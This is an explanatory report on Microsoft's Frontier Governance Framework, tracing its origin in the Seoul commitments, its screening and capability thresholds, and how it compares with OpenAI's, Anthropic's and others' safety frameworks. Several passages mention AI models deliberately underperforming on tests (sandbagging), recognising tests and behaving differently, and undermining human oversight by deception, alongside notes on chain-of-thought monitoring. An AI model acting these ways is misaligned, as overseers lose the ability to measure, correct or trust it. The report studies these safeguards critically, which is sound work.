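# Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework: where it came from, how it works and how outsiders rate it

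## Where did the framework come from, and who at Microsoft is responsible for it?

The Frontier Governance Framework is Microsoft's policy for testing its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release them. Microsoft published it in February 2025 (the 2025 version) and revised it in February 2026 (the 2026 version). It covers only threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or mount a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Other harms from AI products fall under Microsoft's older, general responsible-AI programme, which applies to all the AI models and systems the company develops and deploys.

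Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting the severe risks of such models. Typically the company defines in advance which abilities would make a model count as dangerous, tests its models for those abilities, and promises extra protection, or a halt, if it finds them.

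METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea behind the framework in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic was the first to try it, that September, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reports that OpenAI would deploy its latest technology only if it judged it safe in areas such as cybersecurity and nuclear threats. Executives would decide, and the board could overrule them. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to a copy of METR's list of company policies in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Three leading developers therefore had a framework before governments asked the rest of the industry for one, but Microsoft,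 which was backing OpenAI, did not.

### The Seoul commitments

The request for a framework came at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May 2024. The signatories were Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and ten others from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

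Signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to monitor how close each model comes to them. They explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and what they will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below a threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

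The remaining clauses require signatories to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to all of this. Signatories must also report publicly on how they carry it out and explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play. As proof, each organisation was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

These commitments are demanding, but the signatories judge their own compliance. Each sets its own thresholds, which may be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and then decides whether the remaining risk stays below them. The two governments asked signatories to get input from trusted outsiders, give reasons for each threshold, include concrete examples, and be precise enough that someone could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold,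 but they attached no penalty. *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants in AI Safety*, a Redmond Channel Partner news report from the time, pointed out that the pledges are not legally binding.

In a statement quoted by Redmond Channel Partner, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, welcomed the agreement as "an important acknowledgement of how safety frameworks must help to address risks" that may emerge as frontier models grow more capable. Microsoft still had to set its own thresholds by the Paris summit. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) traces its origin directly to this commitment.

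### What Microsoft had before

Microsoft did not start from nothing, but what it had for frontier models depended heavily on OpenAI.

In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) made voluntary commitments alongside other companies that the White House had convened. For the OpenAI models it sold through its Azure cloud, Microsoft promised to refer customers to any results OpenAI made available from red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. It made stronger commitments for highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future", promising to produce a safety plan before training began and to have independent outside experts test the models before release, including for dangerous capabilities.

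Later that year, the UK government asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of its own AI summit. Microsoft replied that it worked closely on frontier models with OpenAI, which trained them on Microsoft's infrastructure, and that the government should read the two companies' answers together. One of the government's nine headings was "responsible capability scaling", the nearest thing at the time to a safety framework. Under that heading, Microsoft referred the government to a policy that OpenAI was still writing.

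Microsoft also described a review process that it shared with OpenAI. The two companies had together defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one triggered a review before its first release or its later deployment in products. The joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021, carried out these reviews. Staff prepared detailed records for the board of how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, drawing on adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluators. Part of the board's task was to discover what a model could do. By then it had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft ran its own safety review of how the model would behave in a finished product.

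This resembles the later framework in outline, since reaching a capability threshold triggers scrutiny before release. But the two companies shared the thresholds, and Microsoft did not set them out in its reply. They also shared the board, so Microsoft was not solely responsible for the result.

Neither the 2025 version nor the 2026 version mentions the Deployment Safety Board or OpenAI, so the framework does not show whether the joint board still meets. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says it governs "first party" frontier model development, meaning models that Microsoft develops itself rather than those it hosts or sells for another company. Microsoft reviews OpenAI's models separately. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), staff in the general responsible-AI programme reviewed every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI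 Service in 2024.

### The date of publication

The page headers of the 2025 version say only "February 2025". The change log at the back gives the date as "[8] February 2025", and drafters often use square brackets to mark a figure that someone still has to confirm. METR's list, in Longterm Wiki's copy, also gives 8 February 2025, but METR may have taken the date from the change log, so the list may not be independent confirmation.

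In a later policy paper, Microsoft writes that it announced the framework during the Paris AI Action Summit. The summit's main sessions were on 10 and 11 February, at the end of a longer run of events, so an announcement on Saturday 8 February would fit. 8 February is the best date available, and on any of these accounts Microsoft narrowly met the deadline. Meta had published its framework five days earlier.

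Several other signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated page from some time after that summit, lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having signed in Seoul but not yet published a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead of publishing one. In March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve developers with a published policy, including Microsoft.

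### Who wrote it

Microsoft names no authors in either the 2025 or the 2026 version. It acknowledges only that "internal and external experts" advised on the list of tracked capabilities (the dangerous abilities that the framework requires Microsoft to look for), and it does not identify the experts.

Microsoft's other publications suggest which office was responsible for the framework, but not which person. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft presents the framework as one of its new policies for developing and deploying models. Such policies usually come from the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that advises the rest of the company on legal and regulatory requirements. The office decides which new policies to develop, leads the drafting, and consults researchers, engineers, lawyers and other policy specialists. Microsoft does not state that the framework followed this procedure.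 In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft reports that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest rewrite of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for building AI systems, but it gives no such count for the framework.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, is the executive most visibly associated with the framework. She led the company's delegation in Paris and afterwards wrote Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, which cites the framework as an example of the internal rules that AI laboratories now apply. The article contains nothing about who drafted the framework.

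### Who answers for it

Responsibility for the framework is easier to trace than authorship, because the text assigns particular tasks to particular offices. The clearest assignment is to the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews any update before Microsoft adopts it. Crampton signed the forewords of the 2025 and 2026 transparency reports under that title, and Microsoft's policy blog still listed her under it on 1 September 2026. On paper this power is modest, because Microsoft does not say that updates need the officer's approval or that the officer can block them.

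Decisions about releasing a model lie with other people. Once testing is complete, staff send the results to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". With the results goes a recommendation, which has to make the case that:

- safeguards have brought the model down to a low or medium risk level;
- its marginal benefits outweigh whatever risk is left;
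- the safeguards and the documentation will allow Microsoft to deploy it securely.

The Executive Officers or their delegates make the final decision. They are also responsible for judging whether the people who made the recommendation honestly tried to find out everything the model can do.

Microsoft capitalises "Executive Officers" like a defined term, but neither version of the framework defines it. The 2025 transparency report says that executive support for responsible AI starts with the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and with the Responsible AI Council, which Brad Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Smith and Scott already chaired the council in 2023 and still led it in 2026. Microsoft probably means these two, but that is an inference, since none of these documents makes the connection and Nadella would fit the wording too.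 The council meets quarterly to oversee progress across the company, so it seems unlikely to be the body that clears individual models for release.

The lack of requirements for delegates is a bigger gap. Microsoft doesn't set a minimum seniority for them or require them to be independent of the team that built the model. In the 2026 version, experts independent of the development team do decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, but that is a less important decision.

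Internal audit and the board of directors sit above the officers. Microsoft describes their role in one sentence, which places the framework under its ordinary corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". It does not say how often the auditors will review the framework or whether anyone outside the company will see their findings. According to the 2025 transparency report, Microsoft regularly reports progress on responsible AI to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and seeks its guidance. The directors could presumably stop a release, as any company's board could, but Microsoft sets out no procedure for doing so, whereas OpenAI's December 2023 plan expressly allowed its board to reverse a safety decision. Employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation.

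The framework applies to the teams that build Microsoft's first-party models. The most prominent is Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that it might one day train highly capable models, and in August 2026 it opened a public preview of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model built by Suleyman's division. Neither version of the framework names Suleyman or gives the heads of model-building teams a separate task. Their duties come mainly from the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft rewrote so that a team following its requirements for models should also meet the framework's expectations.

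Under the arrangements Microsoft described in 2025, the people who build its AI products are not fully separate from those who oversee them. Designated corporate vice presidents who run product groups are responsible for their groups' compliance with responsible-AI policy, and they also sit on the Responsible AI Council, which oversees those groups. The practical case for including them is that they are the people who can make an engineering team comply.

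## How does the framework decide whether a model may be released?

Microsoft first decides whether the framework applies to a model, then screens the model with general benchmarks. If the results are strong enough, specialists test it for the tracked capabilities and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards bring the rating down. The 2026 version keeps this sequence but changes many of the rules.

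### Which models enter the process

Under the 2025 version, Microsoft had to screen any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, and any other model it expected might have them. It also had to screen any model whose pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, used more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Microsoft said that computing power was an imperfect guide to ability and that it would revisit the threshold.

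The 2026 version drops both tests. Microsoft now screens any model that falls under the frontier-model rules of applicable laws, and it cites the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act as examples. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, which is a tenth of Microsoft's 2025 threshold.

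Microsoft's own reasoning model shows the difference. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the model about 35 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses to process any one token, or piece of text) and a total of 33.55 trillion training tokens before reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (35 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

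This estimate is about 7% of Microsoft's 2025 threshold and 70% of the EU's. It leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its own attempts. The EU counts all training compute, so MAI-Thinking-1 could be above or below the EU's threshold.

In another respect the new scope is narrower. In 2025, Microsoft had to screen any model it expected might be highly capable, however little computing power had gone into it. Now it has to screen an unusually efficient model only if a law covers the model. The Commission can close part of this gap by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but the Commission, rather than Microsoft, makes that judgement. A developer can also try to persuade the Commission that a model above that threshold poses no systemic risk.

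The 2026 version adds a rule for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Microsoft screens a fine-tuned model, whether the original was its own or another company's, if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Both thresholds match the European Commission's guidelines on when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the same fallback figure in those guidelines. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, so most of Microsoft's adaptations of other companies' models probably will too.

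### The first screening

Microsoft calls the screening a leading indicator assessment. It uses benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, for six general abilities:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long inputs;
- spatial understanding and awareness;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

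Microsoft treats these general abilities as precursors to dangerous ones, though none is dangerous in itself. It assumes that a model able to help design a weapon would first show unusual general ability. It wants to move towards testing for the dangerous abilities directly as such tests improve.

Microsoft uses only benchmarks hard enough to separate strong models from stronger ones, meaning those on which the best models typically score below 70%. Each benchmark must also measure an advanced ability rather than a particular application such as predicting financial markets, and contain enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers.

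Benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a contest for strong secondary-school students that AI developers often use as a benchmark. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports scores of 97.0% on the 2025 exam and 94.5% on the 2026 exam. Both are far above the limit, and the second result shows that new questions each year do not keep a test hard enough if their difficulty stays the same. Microsoft does not name the benchmarks in its suite, so outsiders cannot check how promptly it replaces them.

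Microsoft screens models during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. The 2026 version adds a check after post-training, the later phase in which developers shape a model's behaviour and often improve its reasoning. In both versions, Microsoft repeats the screening at least every six months, because new tools and further fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment. In 2025, Microsoft defined these as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the best in most of them. Read literally, that definition exempted a model that only equalled its strongest rivals, even if those rivals were dangerous. The 2026 version keeps the term but deletes the definition, which removes the loophole but leaves no stated rule for when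 a screened model needs the deeper assessment.

### The deeper assessment

In the deeper capability assessment, evaluators test directly for dangerous abilities. They try to get the model to display a tracked capability at a high or critical level, and they record their methods, results and any doubts about whether the tests were valid. (Microsoft AI put structured tests of this kind out of scope for the release of MAI-Thinking-1.) The 2026 version adds that outside evaluators may either test the model themselves or review tests Microsoft has already run.

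A simple test can underestimate what a determined attacker could get a model to do, so evaluators have to make a serious effort to draw out the most it can do, a process called capability elicitation. They may fine-tune the model for the task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. The effort should reflect the resources of the attackers Microsoft has in mind, so a test for misuse by a well-funded group should assume more money and skill than a test for misuse by one amateur.

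The 2026 version also describes how Microsoft plans these tests. For each tracked capability, Microsoft builds a risk model with advice from outside experts. The risk model covers the most important scenarios, who might carry them out, how AI could help or hinder them, how likely and severe they are, and which technical steps are hardest. Microsoft then uses the hardest steps in its screening. If an AI model cannot help an attacker past a step that a scenario depends on, Microsoft can rule out that scenario early.

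In what Microsoft calls a holistic risk assessment, staff rate a model on its test results and on conditions outside it, such as safeguards in the surrounding product and social institutions that make an attack harder. They also consider marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond existing tools and information, including open-weights models that anyone can download. This stops Microsoft from treating a model as dangerous for repeating what a search engine already returns. However, the baseline shifts as new models come out, so if several developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, every release can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows.

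In 2025, Microsoft wrote that the test results and these outside factors "then inform" the rating. In 2026, it changed the wording to "may also inform", which makes the step sound optional.

### What counts as high or critical

The thresholds for the three original capabilities are the same in both versions. Uplift here means the extra ability a model gives a person.

| Tracked capability | High | Critical |
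|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Meaningful uplift to a PhD-level expert in developing and delivering a new threat, or to a person with moderate skills, such as a science education, in developing and delivering a known one | Meaningful uplift to an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |
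| Offensive cyberoperations | Meaningful uplift to an attacker of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of unknown software flaws or writing complex malware | Meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or the means for a well-resourced expert to carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets |
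| Advanced autonomy | Completes a range of generalist tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors itself, or completes the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it |

Microsoft may release a model rated below these levels under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. For example, a model that gives an existing expert some help with a known chemical or biological threat rates only medium.

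Microsoft defends using descriptions in words instead of numerical limits by arguing that the science is young and evaluators need flexibility across different models. With such descriptions, however, two careful evaluators could disagree about whether an uplift was "meaningful". The autonomy thresholds are easier to apply because evaluators can refer to how long a person needs for a task. For release, high and critical ratings both lead to further review and safeguards, and they differ only in the security measures required.

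The 2026 version adds two tracked capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is a model's ability to undermine human oversight, for instance by deception, until people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically and on a large scale. The additions bring Microsoft into line with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which singles out these two risks along with weapons and cyberattacks. METR (2025) built an example safety framework for developers around the same four risks.

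Microsoft has not set thresholds for either of the two new capabilities. It writes that it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Microsoft promises to rate every tracked capability, but evaluators have no criteria for rating these two, so the rule that a model must end up at low or medium has little practical effect for either. OpenAI does set risk tiers for both in a document also called the Frontier Governance Framework. For manipulation, Microsoft also relies on its code of conduct, which forbids customers from using its generative AI services to misinform or manipulate people.

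### Safeguards, the second rating and the pause

Every model that enters screening gets baseline security against theft of its weights. For models rated high, Microsoft promises protection against insiders and most cybercrime groups. It limits access to the weights of its most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams. It also encrypts the weights, layers its defences in case one fails, and hires or assigns people to simulate a theft.

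Microsoft is less definite about how it will secure critical models. It promises them the highest level of security but says that security practice needs more work before it can protect such models effectively. The measures will "likely" include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which would make a large file slow to steal. The 2026 version also refers to a scale of security levels from the research institute RAND but doesn't commit Microsoft to a particular level.

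Safety measures deal with what people can do with the model once they have access to it. Microsoft lists four as examples:

- training the model to refuse harmful requests;
- giving customers documentation of its abilities, limits and prohibited uses;
- monitoring for abuse and responding to incidents;
- releasing the model first to a small group of trusted users.

The 2025 version also said Microsoft would use automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, "as appropriate". The 2026 version omits this and describes incident response in more detail, including reports to regulators. Microsoft may still use such monitoring, but the framework no longer commits it to doing so.

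Once the safeguards are in place, evaluators test the model again. If any rating is still high or critical, work on safeguards continues. When all ratings are low or medium, staff send their recommendation to Microsoft's executives or their delegates, who decide whether to release the model. The recommendation must also show that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so the decision-makers can refuse a model whose ratings are acceptable. Microsoft does not explain how they should weigh benefits against risks. It promises to publish the model's risk classification and relevant test results, except for details that would help attackers or expose commercial secrets.

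If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are adequate. The same promise appears in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a reporting scheme hosted by the OECD, and is unchanged in the 2026 version. It goes further than a ban on release, because Microsoft would also have to stop work on the model. But Microsoft alone judges whether it can reduce a risk enough, and it sets no deadline by which it must conclude that it can't.

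### A worked example

Suppose Microsoft builds a model that can do several days of general office work unaided. When a file is missing or a program fails, the model finds the problem and carries on. This matches the description of high autonomy in the table, so Microsoft may not release the model until its rating falls to medium.

The listed safety measures seem badly suited to a model that can do several days of work on its own. Refusal training works against harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, but preparing a budget isn't harmful. Documentation describes what the model can do without changing it. Abuse monitoring and a limited first release may catch or restrict misuse, but the model can still work alone for just as long. Microsoft could reduce that ability, but customers would be paying for it.

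Microsoft's best reply is that the rating covers risk in use as well as raw ability, and that the holistic assessment includes safeguards in the surrounding system. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes controls that limit which tools and data an agent (a model that takes actions through other software) may use, require human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions, record what the agent does and let an administrator block it. Such controls make a model less dangerous than it would be without them. For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, works only within the user's existing permissions and needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave it.

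The framework partly supports this reply, but it is inconsistent. In one passage, Microsoft promises to keep the model's "risk level" at low or medium. A few paragraphs later, it says evaluators will check that the model's "capabilities" are rated low or medium. Approval gates can lower a model's risk level without changing its capabilities. They also apply only to the product they are built into. A business that reaches the model through Microsoft's cloud and builds its own agent may set looser controls, and a thief who copied the weights would face none.

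The first rating, made before safeguards are applied, includes a holistic assessment that already considers "potential system-level mitigations". Evaluators could therefore count the approval gates at this stage and rate the model medium straight away, without the extra review and security that a high rating brings. The framework allows the hypothetical model to be released only if ratings are read as describing a model in its intended setting.

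### Other changes in 2026 and the laws behind them

In 2025, Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. Under the 2026 version of the framework, it does so only after a material change to a deployed model's risk profile, for example when customers gain the ability to fine-tune it. This saves Microsoft from repeating tests on a model that has not changed. But users can find new ways to exploit an unchanged model, and the main scheduled check left is the six-monthly screening, which uses general benchmarks.

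Microsoft now discusses how to improve the framework at least every twelve months, instead of every six. But it must publish any material revision within 30 days of adopting it, whereas in 2025 it promised to make updates public only "where appropriate". It also explains for the first time how it looks for risks not yet on its list, through red teaming without a fixed target, literature reviews, incident monitoring and conversations with outside experts.

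In the 2026 version's change log, Microsoft attributes the update to the EU Code of Practice and the two state laws. The new review and publication deadlines closely follow California's. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish material modifications, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not define "material". Microsoft says it repeats the deeper assessment less often for a different reason, to match "emerging industry standards".

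In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft writes that the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and mainly make its practice clearer. That may be true of the passages on risk modelling, which could describe work already under way. The claim is harder to reconcile with the new scope and the end of six-monthly deeper assessments, unless Microsoft was not fully following the 2025 rules. The report was published after MAI-Thinking-1's public preview in August 2026 and still links to the February 2026 text, which appears to be the current version.

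The laws turn parts of this voluntary policy into obligations. According to the European Commission, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice or by using another method that they can show is adequate. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

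SB 53 places four main duties on the developers it covers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They must publish a framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents. DLA Piper adds that the framework must address catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Microsoft's process starts during training, so it may catch such a model early, but neither version of its framework has a separate approval step for internal use.

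New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

California also requires large developers to implement their frameworks, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. If Microsoft ignored its promise to pause, it could therefore be breaking the law. To show that the promise applied, a regulator would still have to prove that there was a risk Microsoft could not "sufficiently mitigate".

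## How does it compare with other companies' frameworks?

Like most others, Microsoft's framework describes levels of ability in words and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. In December 2025, METR checked twelve developers' frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Six had all nine: those of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Emirati company G42. Amazon's lacked only the conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether each element was present, which gives little indication of how strict it is. Both Microsoft and Anthropic have revised their policies since.

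### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published a document with the same name as Microsoft's, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, fifteen months after Microsoft's first edition. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company's practices fit legal requirements such as SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, while the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* is therefore the closer counterpart to Microsoft's policy.

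OpenAI's two documents define serious harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal document's definition includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Yet both documents describe the top two tiers for biological weapons in almost the same words, so the broader definition has not lowered the ability a model needs to reach those tiers. Microsoft gives no figure for deaths or damage.

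| | Microsoft, February 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Thresholds | Four levels, described in words; none yet for loss of control or manipulation | Two levels, high and critical, mostly described in words; one includes a numerical measure |
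| What triggers testing | Frontier-model laws or heavy fine-tuning trigger general benchmarks; strong results trigger tests for specific dangers | Any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold without adequate existing safeguards |
| If safeguards fall short | No release, and a pause in development if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough; no clause on rivals | No release; at critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; a clause allows weaker safeguards if a rival acts less safely |
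| Who decides and who checks | Executive Officers or their delegates decide; internal experts choose whether to involve outsiders | OpenAI's leadership decides on expert advice and a board committee oversees it; outsiders test some models |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

METR's comparison describes the policies of three other large developers as they stood in December 2025.

| | Dangers tracked | What a threshold describes | Promises to halt |
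|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) | The minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm | Release and development |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, or how far it would help someone towards one | Release and development |
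| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | Release only |

METR also found that all three companies state when they test their models and have some internal or external oversight. Google DeepMind's list is the closest to Microsoft's 2026 version, while Meta's is much narrower.

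### Anthropic's new approach

Anthropic has moved further from the common design. The research institute GovAI sets out the history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's original policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

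Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February, the same month as Microsoft's revision, saying that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By July the policy had reached version 3.4. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has main sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, with notes on the AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

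Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause development even if the policy does not require it. This makes a pause optional in at least some circumstances, whereas Microsoft still promises to pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Anthropic is more specific than Microsoft about outside scrutiny. Its policy has a section on external review of its risk reports, covering the choice of reviewers, their access, and the timing and contents of the review.

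### Dangerous compared with what?

The companies largely agree on the kind of person they fear a model might help. For known biological weapons, Microsoft's high threshold refers to a person with moderate skills and OpenAI's to a "novice" with a basic technical background. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, and Meta refers to people of low or moderate skill.

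The companies disagree more about the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with what a person could do using the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on these weapons, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. Microsoft uses the tools and models available at the time of the assessment.

Suppose a rival releases an open-weights model that can guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen. A Microsoft model with the same ability would then add little, so evaluators could give it a lower rating. The release would not change the rating under OpenAI's threshold, because its baseline is fixed. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" seems to let ratings fall in the same way as Microsoft's wording does.

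A separate clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share evidence that they are. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

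Microsoft's framework looks stricter because it has no such clause, but its moving baseline could have a similar effect. Microsoft also has no duty to announce that a rival's release contributed to a lower rating, or to keep its safeguards above the rival's. Its approach still has a sensible rationale, since holding back a model protects few people if anyone can already download an equivalent one.

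### What starts the tests

Microsoft is unusual in screening models with general benchmarks before it tests for any specific danger. OpenAI also starts with automated tests that take fewer resources and adds more intensive ones where needed, but its automated tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous abilities. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages from the first idea to the weapon's release, including laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI runs these tests on every model its framework covers before deployment.

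OpenAI's framework also covers some cases that Microsoft's might not. It applies to important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and to distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) whose abilities rise unexpectedly.

Microsoft argues that it needs a filter because it develops and uses a wide range of models, many of them built for speed and efficiency. Testing them all for weapons knowledge would take up the time of scarce experts. But the filter could miss a model trained mainly on virology, which might do badly on software engineering and spatial reasoning but still know something dangerous. OpenAI's tests would be more likely to catch such a model. Microsoft reduces this risk by including the hardest attack steps in its screening.

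OpenAI gives its evaluators more specific instructions for testing. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, the evaluators must find a way around it or use a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability. Microsoft has no rule for this kind of underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

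A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

### When safeguards fall short

Microsoft has to bring every rating down to low or medium, whereas OpenAI leaves the capability rating unchanged and asks whether the safeguards have made the risk small enough. OpenAI explains in its change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". This approach avoids the confusion in Microsoft's framework over whether safeguards must lower a model's risk or its capabilities. OpenAI also dropped its low and medium levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions.

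OpenAI can therefore release a model that it openly rates critical, and it did so in 2026. The episode is also a rare test of a promise to halt development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be critical for cyberattacks. Partly for that reason, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training and evaluation.

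On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, and had rated both critical for cyberattacks and high for biological and chemical weapons.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt "further development" at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI described a partial halt that came before the formal rating. Whether this met the requirement depends on when OpenAI settled on those safeguards and whether smaller training runs count as development. Microsoft's promise to "pause development and deployment" is also unclear about smaller training runs.

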